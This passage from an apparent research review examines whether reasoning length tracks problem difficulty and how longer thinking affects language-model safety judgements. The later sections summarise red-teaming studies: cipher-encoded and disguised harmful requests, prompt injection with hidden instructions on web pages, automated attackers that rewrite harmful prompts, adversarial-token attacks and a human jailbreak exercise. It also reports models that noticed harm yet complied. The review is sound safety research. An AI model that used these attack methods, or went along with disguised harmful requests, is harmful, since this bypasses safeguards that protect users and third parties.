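Reasoning models wrote much more at every difficulty level, but the length of their responses did not grow proportionally faster with difficulty. From the easiest set to the hardest, the number of tokens rose by a factor of about 3.3 for Llama and 3.2 for the other two models. Part of this growth may be because harder problems have longer solutions. The extra tokens also helped far more on the hard problems. DeepSeek-R1 beat Llama by 1.5 percentage points on ASDiv and by 21 points on MATH500.

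*Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning, attributes some overthinking to low confidence in intermediate results, which makes a model check them repeatedly. Much of this checking is easy to remove. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ on its own correct responses after cutting redundant solutions, and the best version used 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH500 with no loss of accuracy.

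What counts as overthinking depends on the model as well as the problem. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) gave simple questions to 14 models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. On simple reasoning tasks, thinking mainly helped models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters. A small model can need several written steps for a date calculation that a large model finds trivial.

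*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) proposes a way to separate useful reasoning from waste, which a token count alone can't do. The researchers take a finished reasoning trace, cut it after each step, and have the model answer several times from each cut. They look for the earliest cut that gives the highest accuracy. For example, if the accuracy of a ten-step trace first peaks when it is cut after step 4, the last six steps were unnecessary. If accuracy falls from 90% at step 4 to 70% at step 10, those steps also made the model's answers less accurate.

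Some newer models avoid the most obvious waste of reasoning tokens on easy tasks. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on simple tasks such as finding the largest item in a list. The models were almost always right even without reasoning. With reasoning on, they didn't use more tokens as the lists got longer.

### Length as problems get harder

The same study also has some of the best evidence that reasoning length can reflect the work a problem requires. Its mathematical analysis shows that for certain tasks, such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a long string, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. GPT-5.2's token use grew linearly with the size of these problems at every effort level, and its accuracy stayed close to perfect. With reasoning disabled, its accuracy quickly fell to chance.

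In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles of adjustable size to study what happens when problems become too hard. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each size and simulated every move to check it.

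As the puzzles grew, all five reasoning models in this part of the study wrote more thinking tokens and their accuracy fell. Near the puzzle size where accuracy reached zero, they began to write fewer tokens, even though most were far below their token limits. This drop in tokens was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Critics questioned whether the puzzles measured reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move, so extra disks mainly make the answer longer. With 15 disks, the solution has 32,767 moves. At five tokens per move, listing them would take over 160,000 tokens, but Shojaee and colleagues allowed only 64,000. In a preliminary test, the critics asked for a short program that prints the moves, and several models solved the 15-disk puzzle in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion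 of Thinking* (2025) adds that some of the original river-crossing puzzles had no solution. These objections weaken the claim that the models cannot reason about hard problems, but they don't explain away the drop in tokens, which may be a reasonable response to a task that the model can't finish.

Later evidence on the drop is mixed. *SokoBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B on box-pushing puzzles in corridors of different lengths. Token use rose almost linearly with corridor length and did not decline on the hardest puzzles.

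The drop did appear in most of the models from 2026 that Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, tested on much harder problems. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems. Those at level 0 have known solutions. Those at levels 1 to 3 were unsolved when the researchers collected them, and a solution at level 3 would be a major breakthrough. The models ran at their highest effort settings. The table gives the average number of output tokens in failed attempts:

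| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 81,900 | 81,600 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65,600 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60,900 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |

Four of the five models wrote less at level 3 than at level 0. The level 0 averages come from fewer than ten attempts per model, and the levels reflect the researchers' judgement, so the exact slopes are unreliable. In the traces, the open-weight models changed their approach more often on harder problems, which may help explain the decline. Kimi K2.6 switched approaches 1.86 times per 1,000 tokens at level 2 and 3.41 times at level 3. On one problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and then submitted a guess.

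A short reasoning trace can come from an easy problem or from one that the model gave up on. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 16,300 tokens when it solved a problem and 19,900 when it failed at level 3, so a reader could hardly tell from the token count alone whether it had succeeded.

### Problems unlike the training data

Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning length tracks difficulty at all when problems differ from a model's training data. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid, and included the full record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved each one. The number of steps A* needs measures a maze's difficulty exactly, and such a measure is rarely available for ordinary questions.

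The model solved 80% of new mazes of the same type, and its traces were roughly as long as the A* records. On mazes from a different generator, the two lengths were no longer related. The researchers also removed all the walls, which makes the task trivial for A*. The model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 open grids, and on some it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. The researchers conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, and that the apparent link with difficulty comes from approximate recall.

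This experiment shows that a model can appear to adjust its thinking to difficulty without doing so. It is weaker evidence about large reasoning models, because the maze model learned only by copying records of A* searches, without reinforcement learning, and was never trained on an open grid. A model trained on millions of varied problems encounters fewer unfamiliar ones.

Large models show signs of the same dependence on familiar problems. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move river-crossing puzzle. They suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training.

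*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) separates the difficulty of a question from its length. It measures the difficulty of logic formulas by how much work a standard solving program has to do, and compares hard formulas with easier ones of similar size. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens for the hard formulas and 557 for the easy ones, and Llama 4 wrote fewer tokens for the hard ones. In one test, the correlation between token count and difficulty fell from 0.33 to −0.01 after the researchers controlled for formula length, because the model wrote more about longer formulas, which also tended to be harder. However, a formula that is hard for a solving program may not be hard for a language model in the same way.

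The relationship between response length and difficulty also depends on the type of answer. In *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), responses grew longer as logic problems became more complex when the statement being judged was definitely true or false. When the correct answer was "uncertain", lengths varied much more and their correlation with complexity was weaker, at 0.485.

### Effort, habit or a sign of being lost

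Researchers interpret a long reasoning trace in at least three ways. The problem may require that much work, the model may have learned in training to write long traces, or it may be failing to make progress. These interpretations lead to different predictions.

If a model needs long reasoning to solve a task, removing tokens should reduce its accuracy, and tasks that require more work should take more tokens. Both were true of GPT-5.2 on the string-counting tasks. If the length is a habit, it should depend on what training rewarded and on how familiar a problem looks. The 901-token sum, the image model that learned to write longer answers for no gain, and the maze experiment all fit this second prediction.

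If models write long traces because they are lost, their failed attempts should be longer than their successful ones. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in every model they checked. GLM 5.1 averaged 18,200 tokens when it was right and 62,100 when it was wrong. Most of its correct answers were to easier problems, though, so difficulty could explain some of the gap. In *SokoBench*, wrong answers varied more in length than correct ones, mainly because some models repeated the same steps until they ran out of tokens. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied questions about what other people know or believe. Errors clustered among the very longest responses, most clearly on the most complex of its three question sets.

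*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compared repeated attempts at individual AIME questions. On several of them, R1's accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning trace, peaked and then fell. The added reasoning seems to be useful work before the peak and a sign of confusion after it, so longer reasoning can mean different things on the same problem. This evidence is only correlational, whereas *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) varies the length directly.

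Comparisons of reasoning length between models are even less reliable. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), token counts rose with puzzle difficulty. Kimi K2 wrote the most tokens, but GPT-5 was the most accurate at every difficulty and the most economical with tokens. The study's measure of how efficiently a trace moves towards its answer had almost no correlation with token count (−0.05).

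Reasoning length is an imperfect sign of difficulty, even in mathematics and puzzles, where researchers can check the answers. To infer difficulty from it, they need to use one model at one effort setting and compare prompts of similar length, familiarity and required answer length. They also need to check whether the model succeeded, because it may write little about a problem that is far too hard for it.

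## The difficulty of a safety judgement, and how long models think about it

Researchers can measure a puzzle's difficulty by counting the moves in its solution, but they have no equivalent count for a safety judgement. They can easily confuse a hard judgement with a hard task, a serious harm or a long prompt. A study that mixes these up may find that a model thinks longer about "difficult" harmful requests without showing that it spends longer deciding whether to answer them.

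### What makes a judgement hard

How hard a safety judgement is depends on the rules as well as the request. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks messages against a list of policies, and it labels the difficulty of each pairing of message and policy as low or high. The label reflects how ambiguous or complex the message, the policy or both are. For example, a cruel joke about a politician may be easy to judge under a rule against threats but hard under one against harassment.

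Task difficulty, the severity of the possible harm and the length of the prompt can all vary independently of judgement difficulty, as four requests show:

| Request | Task difficulty | Judgement difficulty | Possible harm | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the prime number theorem without complex analysis | High | Low | None | Short |
| Write a letter threatening to kill my former boss | Low | Low | Serious | Short |
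| How many of these sleeping tablets would be dangerous? | Low | High | Serious | Short |
| Fix 300 lines of code for a "backup tool" that secretly copies a colleague's passwords | High | High | Serious | Long |

Mathematicians did not find a proof of the first kind until the late 1940s, but nobody has to think about whether it is safe to share. The threatening letter is also easy to judge, because the harm is plain, but any model could write it in seconds. The question about tablets has a simple answer, but it could come from a worried parent or from somebody who is considering suicide. A model has to work out what the code does before it can judge the request.

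If a model's thinking time depended on the difficulty of the task, it would think longest about the proof and the code. If it depended on the difficulty of the judgement, the model would think longest about the tablets and the code; if on severity, about everything except the proof; and if on prompt length, about only the code. All four explanations predict long thinking about the code, so a test made up of requests like it cannot distinguish between them.

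Existing scales measure some of these properties better than others. *SafeRBench* grades 1,128 harmful requests by severity. A request is low-risk if it concerns an individual and lacks actionable detail, medium-risk if it targets a group, and high-risk if it promotes harm across a society or calls for wide distribution. These grades are a poor measure of how hard a request is to judge, since an open call for mass violence is high-risk but easy to judge.

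*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a complexity scale that is closer to judgement difficulty. Level 1 covers explicit requests, level 2 covers indirect ones such as role-play, and level 3 covers requests that involve ciphers, code, technical terms or several steps. But many of the level 3 features also make the task itself harder. When Wei and colleagues have a language model assign the levels, they also instruct it to use length as a cue, with one-sentence questions at level 1 and prompts of more than four sentences at level 3 or above. By that rule, the question about sleeping tablets would be at level 1.

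The tablets and the code are also hard to judge for different reasons. Thinking longer makes the code much easier to judge, because the evidence is in the prompt and a model can find it by reading carefully. It doesn't help much with the tablets, because most of the evidence is outside the prompt and a model can't work out who is asking by reasoning.

### What further thought is worth

Thinking about whether to answer is useful only if it might change the decision. A calculation with invented costs shows when this is likely. Suppose that answering a harmful request costs 10, refusing a harmless one costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. If p is the chance that an answer would do harm, then

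expected cost of answering = 10 × p

expected cost of refusing = 1 × (1 − p)

A model that has to decide at once should choose whichever of its two options has the lower expected loss. Certainty about whether the request is harmful would make every decision correct and reduce the loss to zero, so its value equals the lower of the two expected losses.

Certainty is worth only 0.01 when a request is almost certainly harmful (p = 0.99) or almost certainly harmless (p = 0.001), because refusing the first and answering the second each have an expected loss of 0.01. At p = 0.1, answering has an expected loss of 1 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.9, so certainty is worth 0.9, or ninety times as much. The table adds a second case in which answering a harmful request has a loss of 1,000.

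| Chance of harm | Value of certainty if a harmful answer costs 10 | Value of certainty if a harmful answer costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The value is highest where the two expected costs are equal:

p at the peak = 1 ÷ (cost of a harmful answer + 1)

This is about 0.09 when the loss from a harmful answer is 10, and about 0.001 when the loss is 1,000. More severe harm therefore makes thinking more valuable for requests that look almost harmless, but makes no difference for requests that are almost certainly harmful. The most dangerous request may not need the most thought. A death threat needs very little, while a question about a lethal virus that almost certainly comes from a biology student may need a great deal.

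In practice, thinking doesn't make a model certain. Suppose its verdict is right 90% of the time, for harmful and harmless requests alike, and answering a harmful request carries a loss of 10, compared with 1 for refusing a harmless one. If the initial probability of harm, p, is 0.1, following the verdict gives an expected loss of 0.19, made up of 0.1 from the harmful requests it answers and 0.09 from the harmless ones it refuses. The best choice without thinking has an expected loss of 0.9, so thinking reduces the loss by 0.71. Thinking has no value at p = 0.99 or p = 0.001, because the initial evidence is so strong that the model does better to ignore a verdict that contradicts it. It also has no value at p = 0.1 when a harmful answer carries a loss of 1,000, because answering one in ten harmful requests would then be worse than refusing every request.

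The calculation also shows why disguised requests are a problem for any system that decides how much to think. Suppose a careful reader would give a disguised request a 0.1 chance of being harmful, but a model's first estimate is 0.001. With a cost of 10, the model would value certainty at 0.01 instead of 0.9, and it would stop thinking far too early. It would have to think longer to find the information that justifies thinking longer. Greater reasoning ability won't solve this if the model never uses it to consider whether the request is harmful.

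With an ambiguous request such as the one about tablets, certainty would be valuable, but thinking can't provide it. A model may do better to ask a question, or give an answer that is safe on either reading, than to reason for another thousand tokens. The calculation leaves out both options and uses arbitrary costs, so it can't be used to decide how many tokens a real request should get. It does show that neither severity nor the chance of harm is, on its own, a good guide to how long a model should think.

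It also suggests that thinking should add little on test sets made up mostly of clear cases. Ri and colleagues likewise note that some prompts are clear enough for a model to decide correctly at once. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) tests guard models, which screen the messages going in and out of a chatbot. When the researchers kept the training texts the same and removed only the reasoning, the guard was no less accurate. They suggest that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve accuracy, which leaves open whether it would help on harder cases.

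### More thinking, but not about safety

Wei and colleagues report the most detailed token counts for disguised requests in an ordinary reasoning model. They tested Qwen3-1.7B on harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, which has requests in plain form and with jailbreak wording, and Strata-Sword, which has jailbreak prompts at its three levels of complexity. They measured the length of each reasoning trace and the share of it that concerned safety.

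| Prompts | Thinking tokens | ASR | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when it complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 596 | 34% | 36.8% | 17.6% |
| SORRY-Bench, jailbreak | 743 | 50% | 27.9% | 15.7% |
| Strata-Sword, level 1 | 371 | 9% | 55.1% | 27.2% |
| Strata-Sword, level 2 | 712 | 36% | 41.9% | 18.7% |
| Strata-Sword, level 3 | 1,096 | 58% | 24.8% | 6.4% |

From level 1 to level 3, the model's thinking almost tripled in length, yet its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 9% to 58%. The share of the trace about safety fell at each level, both when the model refused and when it complied, so someone who looked only at the number of thinking tokens might wrongly conclude that the model was responding well to harder judgements.

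The number of safety-related tokens could rise even as their share falls, since 25% of a long trace may be more than 55% of a short one. Multiplying the shares by the average trace length gives a rough estimate of that number, assuming traces were equally long whether the model refused or complied. This gives about 195 safety-related tokens at level 1, 239 at level 2 and 155 at level 3. The rest of the trace grew from about 176 tokens to 473 and then 941, so on this estimate all of the growth between levels 1 and 3 was in text unrelated to safety.

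The conclusion does not depend heavily on the assumption of equal lengths. If traces were twice as long when the model complied, the estimate of safety reasoning would fall from 187 tokens at level 1 to 124 at level 3. If they were twice as long when it refused, the estimate would be about 200 at level 1 and 189 at level 3. In both cases, safety reasoning does not grow, while the total triples.

A bigger weakness is how Wei and colleagues identified safety reasoning. They split each trace into sentences and counted a sentence as safety-related if it contained any of about two dozen strings, such as "harm", "risk", "safe" or "cannot". Any sentence with the word "pharmacy" or "whatever" therefore counts, because those words contain "harm" and "hate". "Why would anybody need this?" doesn't count, though it may be the most useful thought in the trace. The method also overstates how much reasoning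 goes into refusals, because a sentence like "I cannot help with this" counts as safety reasoning even if the model gives no reason.

That last problem affects the comparison between refusals and compliance more than the comparison between levels. The safety share fell from 55.1% to 24.8% among refusals alone, all of which presumably contained some refusal language. The table covers only one small model and harmful prompts, and the levels mix hard judgements with hard tasks. A request in cipher takes tokens to decode even if its content is harmless. Wei and colleagues argue that safety reasoning has to grow with the complexity of an attack, and they base a training method on this. But the counts alone don't show that more safety reasoning would have prevented the harmful answers.

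Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, sorted passages of reasoning by content instead of matching keywords. Their categories were questions about whether a request breaks the rules, safe statements, harmful statements and neutral ones. The questions were common in traces that led to safe answers and almost absent from traces that led to unsafe ones. They were also more likely than any other kind of passage to come directly before a safe statement. As with the keyword counts, this is a correlation, and a model already inclined to refuse may be more likely to question whether a request breaks the rules.

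Kim and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty about its next token just before each passage. It was lowest before these questions, at 1.296, compared with 1.451 to 1.549 before the other kinds of passage. The model seems to have questioned the request when the next words were fairly predictable, which is surprising because a person might ask "Is this allowed?" out of doubt. However, uncertainty about the next word is different from uncertainty about harm, so the result doesn't rule out that doubts about safety prompt the questions in some other way.

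Safety reasoning may depend more on how severe a request is than on how hard it is to judge. In *SafeRBench*, GPT-4o divided the traces of 19 reasoning models into short passages and labelled each by purpose. The share of tokens spent on pointing out violations or turning towards a safer answer rose with the severity of the request. The calculation above implies that this extra effort is often misplaced, because a request that is obviously very harmful is easy to refuse. But the dataset contains only harmful requests, and the study measured a share of tokens, so the absolute amount of safety reasoning could follow a different pattern.

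In cybersecurity and privacy, models often recognised a request's harmful purpose and still gave the answers that were easiest to put into practice. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards being helpful, particularly when a request involves code or technical instructions. The judgement was apparently not too hard for the models in these cases, and they failed after making it.

### Aims that a model has to infer

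A request becomes harder to judge if the model has to work out its purpose. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested this while keeping the harmful purpose the same. They built longer texts around 100 harmful requests. One version of each text stated the request openly. The others only implied it, so the model had to combine several pieces of information to see it. The final question to the model was neutral and the same in every version.

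The table shows the share of safe responses, averaged over 15 models. Some versions also contained thousands of tokens from unrelated books.

| Unrelated text | Harmful aim stated | Harmful aim implied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| Up to 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| Up to 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Even without any unrelated text, the models gave harmful answers to almost half of the requests they had to infer, although they had refused or avoided all of the same requests when they were stated openly. The models differed widely. With the longest texts and implied aims, GPT-5.2 was safe 75% to 82% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 2% to 14% of the time, depending on how the pieces fitted together. The true rates of harmful help are probably somewhat higher, because the grader counted a response as unsafe only if it got the maximum score for fulfilling the request, so partly harmful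 answers counted as safe.

To check whether the models were simply struggling to follow the text, Fu and colleagues built harmless versions with the same structure. GPT-OSS-20B correctly worked out the implied aim in 95% to 100% of them, but with the longest texts it responded safely to only 40% to 53% of the harmful versions. This is good evidence that judgement difficulty and task difficulty are separate, since the model could nearly always work out the aim but often failed to object when it was harmful. In 161 of 300 cases, at least one of the pieces even contained a hint of the harm.

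Reasoning length made a large difference. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B at three effort settings on implied aims in 16,000-token texts, and sorted the unsafe responses by what went wrong in the reasoning.

| Effort | Average reasoning length | Safe responses | Did not recognise the harm | Warned about the harm but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
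| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model wrote the equivalent of two or three sentences, which may be just enough to piece together the request's aim. Fu and colleagues suggest that working out the aim and recognising its harm compete for limited reasoning. Most of the improvement at high effort came from recognising the harm more often. The share of responses that failed to recognise it fell by 60 percentage points between low and high effort, while the share that gave a warning but complied anyway fell by 10 points.

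Extra reasoning also helped most when the harmful aim was hardest to find. With no unrelated text, the larger GPT-OSS-120B was safe 72% of the time at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high, so moving from medium to high made little difference. With 64,000 tokens of unrelated text, the figures were 12%, 40% and 63%, so the model was still improving at the highest setting. This fits the calculation about the value of thought, because extra reasoning helped most when it could still change the model's view of the request. But the figures cover only harmful aims, so some of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to refuse requests in general.

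The two GPT-OSS models would have needed to switch to high effort on their own for these requests, and a neutral question at the end of a long document does little to prompt that. If a user leaves the effort setting on low, the model can follow and explain a harmful plan but seldom identifies its purpose.

### Why trace lengths are hard to compare

Comparisons of thinking length between benign and harmful requests are hard to interpret because the length also depends on whether the model decides to help. A model that refuses doesn't have to work out how to do the task, so its trace may be short even if the safety judgement was hard.

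*HarmThoughts* (2026) contains 1,018 reasoning traces, all from open-weight models, that average 56 sentences each. But the researchers kept only traces labelled harmful or partly harmful, so their length can't be compared with that of safe traces.

The models in *SafeRBench* also differed widely in what they used their reasoning for. In the smallest R1 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 41% of the tokens in the average trace were directly harmful content and 27% were defensive. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 2% and 59%. A count of thinking tokens would therefore not distinguish between two models that could write equally long traces about the same harmful request but use them for nearly opposite purposes.

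The length of a model's reasoning can also depend on features unrelated to difficulty. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that DeepSeek-R1 reasons for much longer about moral and cultural questions in English than in Chinese. If a dataset had more English prompts among its ambiguous requests than among its other requests, R1 would appear to respond to ambiguity. Training a model specifically to reason about safety can make the length of its reasoning match difficulty more closely. The model trained this way in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) thinks least about requests for hate speech and most about more ambiguous requests for unqualified advice.

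### When the judgement is the task

Models think longer about hard judgements when the user asks for a judgement. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, showed people and models pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a policy on hate speech. The posts varied in their slurs, topics, authors, replies and numbers of likes. A pair with one racist post and one inoffensive post is easy to judge by the slur alone. If both posts contain the same slur, the reader has to weigh everything else.

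Davidson's experiment is unusually well controlled because the difficulty was set in advance instead of inferred from the responses, and the posts were all about the same length. Each of 1,854 people judged 15 pairs of posts, and six reasoning models then judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one, people took 31% longer than on other pairs. All six models also wrote longer traces for these pairs, from 51% longer for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% longer for Qwen 3.5 9B.

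The results separate the difficulty of a judgement from the severity of the content especially clearly. Pairs in which neither post contained a slur were the least offensive but among the hardest to decide. People took 69% longer on them than on pairs of a racist post and one without a slur, while Gemini used 109% more thinking tokens and Qwen 1,009% more. If severity had determined the amount of thinking, the pairs without slurs should have needed the least. Grok 4 also used more than ten times as many tokens to choose between a homophobic post and a racist one as to choose between a racist post and one without a slur. The racist post was equally severe in both cases, so the main change was how hard it was to choose.

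Reasoning length in tokens was much better at identifying difficult kinds of pair than difficult individual pairs. When Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs, the correlation between a model's reasoning length and people's response time was between 0.85 and 0.93. For single decisions, it was only 0.15 to 0.19. Differences in reading speed and distraction add noise to people's response times, which limits how high the second correlation could be. A moderator could use reasoning length to find the types of post that need human review, but it would be a weak guide to any one post.

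The models also agreed with the person less often when they reasoned for longer. On the 20% of pairs that a model thought about least, it chose the same post as the person 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On the 20% that it thought about most, it did so 51% to 63% of the time, not much more than chance. The pairs have no correct answer, so the disagreement doesn't mean that the models reasoned badly.

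Davidson's result conflicts with the token counts from Wei and colleagues only if thinking length reflects a single kind of difficulty. Davidson's experiment asked models to make the judgement, while in Wei and colleagues' experiment users asked for instructions, code or a story, and the model had to consider the judgement unprompted. Both results make sense if thinking length mostly depends on the difficulty of the requested task. On that account, ordinary models often use more computation on requests that are hard to judge, because disguised requests also tend to be harder tasks, but their thinking about safety does not increase to match the difficulty of the judgement.

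The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. The estimate that safety reasoning stays flat comes from one model with 1.7 billion parameters and a crude list of keywords, and Davidson tested larger models with a different kind of prompt. The best test would be requests like the one about sleeping tablets, where the task is easy and the safety judgement is hard. If reasoning length depends on how hard the task is, a model should think about them only briefly. Researchers could measure this directly by counting total and safety-related tokens on matched requests like those in *OpenSafeIntent*, which keep the task the same and change the apparent intent.

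## What happens when one model is made to think longer

If a model thinks too little about safety by default, a developer could ask it to think more. Researchers test whether this works by changing only how much a single model thinks, without turning thinking off. In most of these experiments, extra thinking helped models follow a clear rule that an attacker wanted them to break. It helped less consistently with harmful requests, partly because the rules for those are less clear.

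### Teaching a model the policy

A model can only apply a safety policy if it knows one, and ordinary safety training doesn't show the model the policy. Developers use their written rules to decide which responses to reward, and the model learns from the examples alone. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how Melody Guan and colleagues taught the policy directly to the company's o-series reasoning models:

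1. They trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They gave it safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of the policy, and collected its reasoning and answers.
3. They kept the responses that scored well with a second model, which could read the policy.
4. They deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the first model on the prompts, reasoning and answers that remained.
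5. They used reinforcement learning, with scores from the second model as the reward, to improve the reasoning further.

Step 4 makes the model reproduce reasoning about a policy that is no longer in the prompt, so it has to learn what the policy says. Nobody has to write or label the responses by hand.

In one published example, a user sent o1 a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and told it to answer without printing the decoded text. In its reasoning trace, o1 decoded the message and found a question about how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website to avoid the police. It then considered the policy on helping people break the law, and refused. A model that had to answer immediately could not have decoded the message and considered the policy first.

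On published tests, o1 balanced resisting jailbreaks with answering the safe prompts in *XSTest* better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro did. Those models differ from o1 in many ways besides thinking, so the comparison can't show what the thinking contributed. The quality of the reasoning may also matter. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version of deliberative alignment that trains weaker models on reasoning from stronger ones, and the larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts.

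In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI isolated the effect of longer thinking by running the same models at different effort settings. One of their tests combined 60 harmful prompts with 35 published jailbreaks. For each prompt, they averaged the safety scores of the worst 10% of responses, to imitate an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best. By this measure, o1-mini, o1-preview and o1 all became safer almost steadily as they used more computation. The test had no benign prompts, so it didn't measure whether the models also became more likely to refuse those.

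### Attacks with a clear right answer

Zaremba and colleagues mostly used artificial tasks because they wanted to separate the effect of thinking from disputes about what counts as harmful. In the mathematics tasks, for example, they told the model to ignore everything between two markers and then asked it a question. The attacker could write anything between the markers. The researchers did not train the models against any of the attacks or tell them what to expect.

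| Task | What counted as a successful attack | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and competition mathematics | The model answered 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7 | Success fell, often towards zero |
| Answering a question from a web page with hidden instructions | The model wrote "COMPROMISED" | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Following clear rules from OpenAI's specification for its models | The model broke the rule | Success fell |
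| Classifying altered images | The model gave the wrong label | Success fell slightly |
| Refusing harmful prompts that an attacker kept rewriting | The answer was useful for the original harmful purpose | Little change |

In some of the mathematics results, the attack success rate rose with more thinking before it fell. One attack filled the space between the markers with many example questions, each answered with seven times the correct result. For the attack to succeed, a model has to solve the problem, spot the pattern and multiply its answer by seven. The models apparently couldn't do this with very little thinking, so the attack failed. It succeeded more often with somewhat more thinking, then its success rate fell towards zero as thinking increased further.

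A published trace from a similar attack shows how the extra thinking can help. The attacker's examples all gave 42 as the answer. The model considered following them but worked out that they were inside the section it had to ignore, so it multiplied 66 by 53 and got 3,498.

Because attack success rises and then falls as effort increases, comparisons between only two effort settings are unreliable. A researcher who tested the lowest setting and a middle one could conclude that thinking makes a model less safe, while one who tested the middle and highest settings would find the opposite. Attack success may also be low at the lowest setting because the model is too weak to do what the attacker wants, as with the looped models that wrote little of substance after one loop.

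The researchers also tried attacks that require full access to the model's parameters, which outsiders normally don't have. They replaced ordinary tokens with lists of numbers adjusted to produce the attacker's answer. More thinking still helped in nearly all the tasks, but with enough of these artificial tokens the attack worked at every setting they tried. The models were most vulnerable when the real question was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

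### Why misuse prompts showed little gain

The exception in the table is the task closest to ordinary misuse. Zaremba and colleagues built an automated attacker around a smaller reasoning model. The attacker rewrote each harmful prompt up to 25 times and learned from its failures. More thinking gave o1-preview and o1-mini little protection, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every effort setting.

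The researchers blame the ambiguity of the task. One of the original prompts was a request for ways to hide plans for suicide from crisis helplines and keep online searches private. The attacker turned it into a request for an educational comparison of online privacy tools. OpenAI's policy allows a model to answer that request, but the grader compared the answer with the original prompt and could count it as a success for the attacker.

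Past-tense questions caused a similar problem. An attack that filled the prompt with examples succeeded on less than 5% of the ordinary harmful prompts, but on up to 25% once the researchers rewrote them in the past tense. Again, more thinking did not seem to help. When asked how people used to get away with plagiarism, for instance, the model gave a general account of copying and paraphrasing without citation. The grader marked the response as a failure, although the researchers saw nothing illegal in it.

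An ambiguous policy can hide a real improvement, as the following example shows by applying Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for measured ASR to invented rates. Suppose the grader catches 90% of the answers that break the policy and wrongly flags 50% of those that don't. If more thinking cuts the true ASR from 20% to zero, the measured rate falls only from 58% to 50%. Even that difference nearly disappears when an attacker gets several tries. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, five tries have a 97% chance of producing at least one apparent success against a model that never breaks its policy.

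Zaremba and colleagues support their explanation with sample responses but report no figures from regrading the answers against OpenAI's policy. The flat result could therefore still partly reflect a real failure to recognise harm. An answer the policy allows may also help the person who wrote the original prompt.

The researchers list four conditions for a safe response to an attack. The model must be able to tell instructions from other text, a policy must exist, the model must know the policy, and the model must be able to apply it to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that thinking longer helps with the last condition. They compare the model to a judge who decides better with more time but can't repair a badly written law.

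### Forty people against one model

Tests that use automated graders and artificial tasks don't show whether more thinking would slow down a human attacker. Zaremba and colleagues therefore had 40 people attack o1-preview at five effort settings and had experts judge the results. The attackers didn't know which setting they faced, and the researchers randomised the order. The attacks covered erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm.

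The attackers continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each setting. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four settings, which gave 80 transferred prompts per setting.

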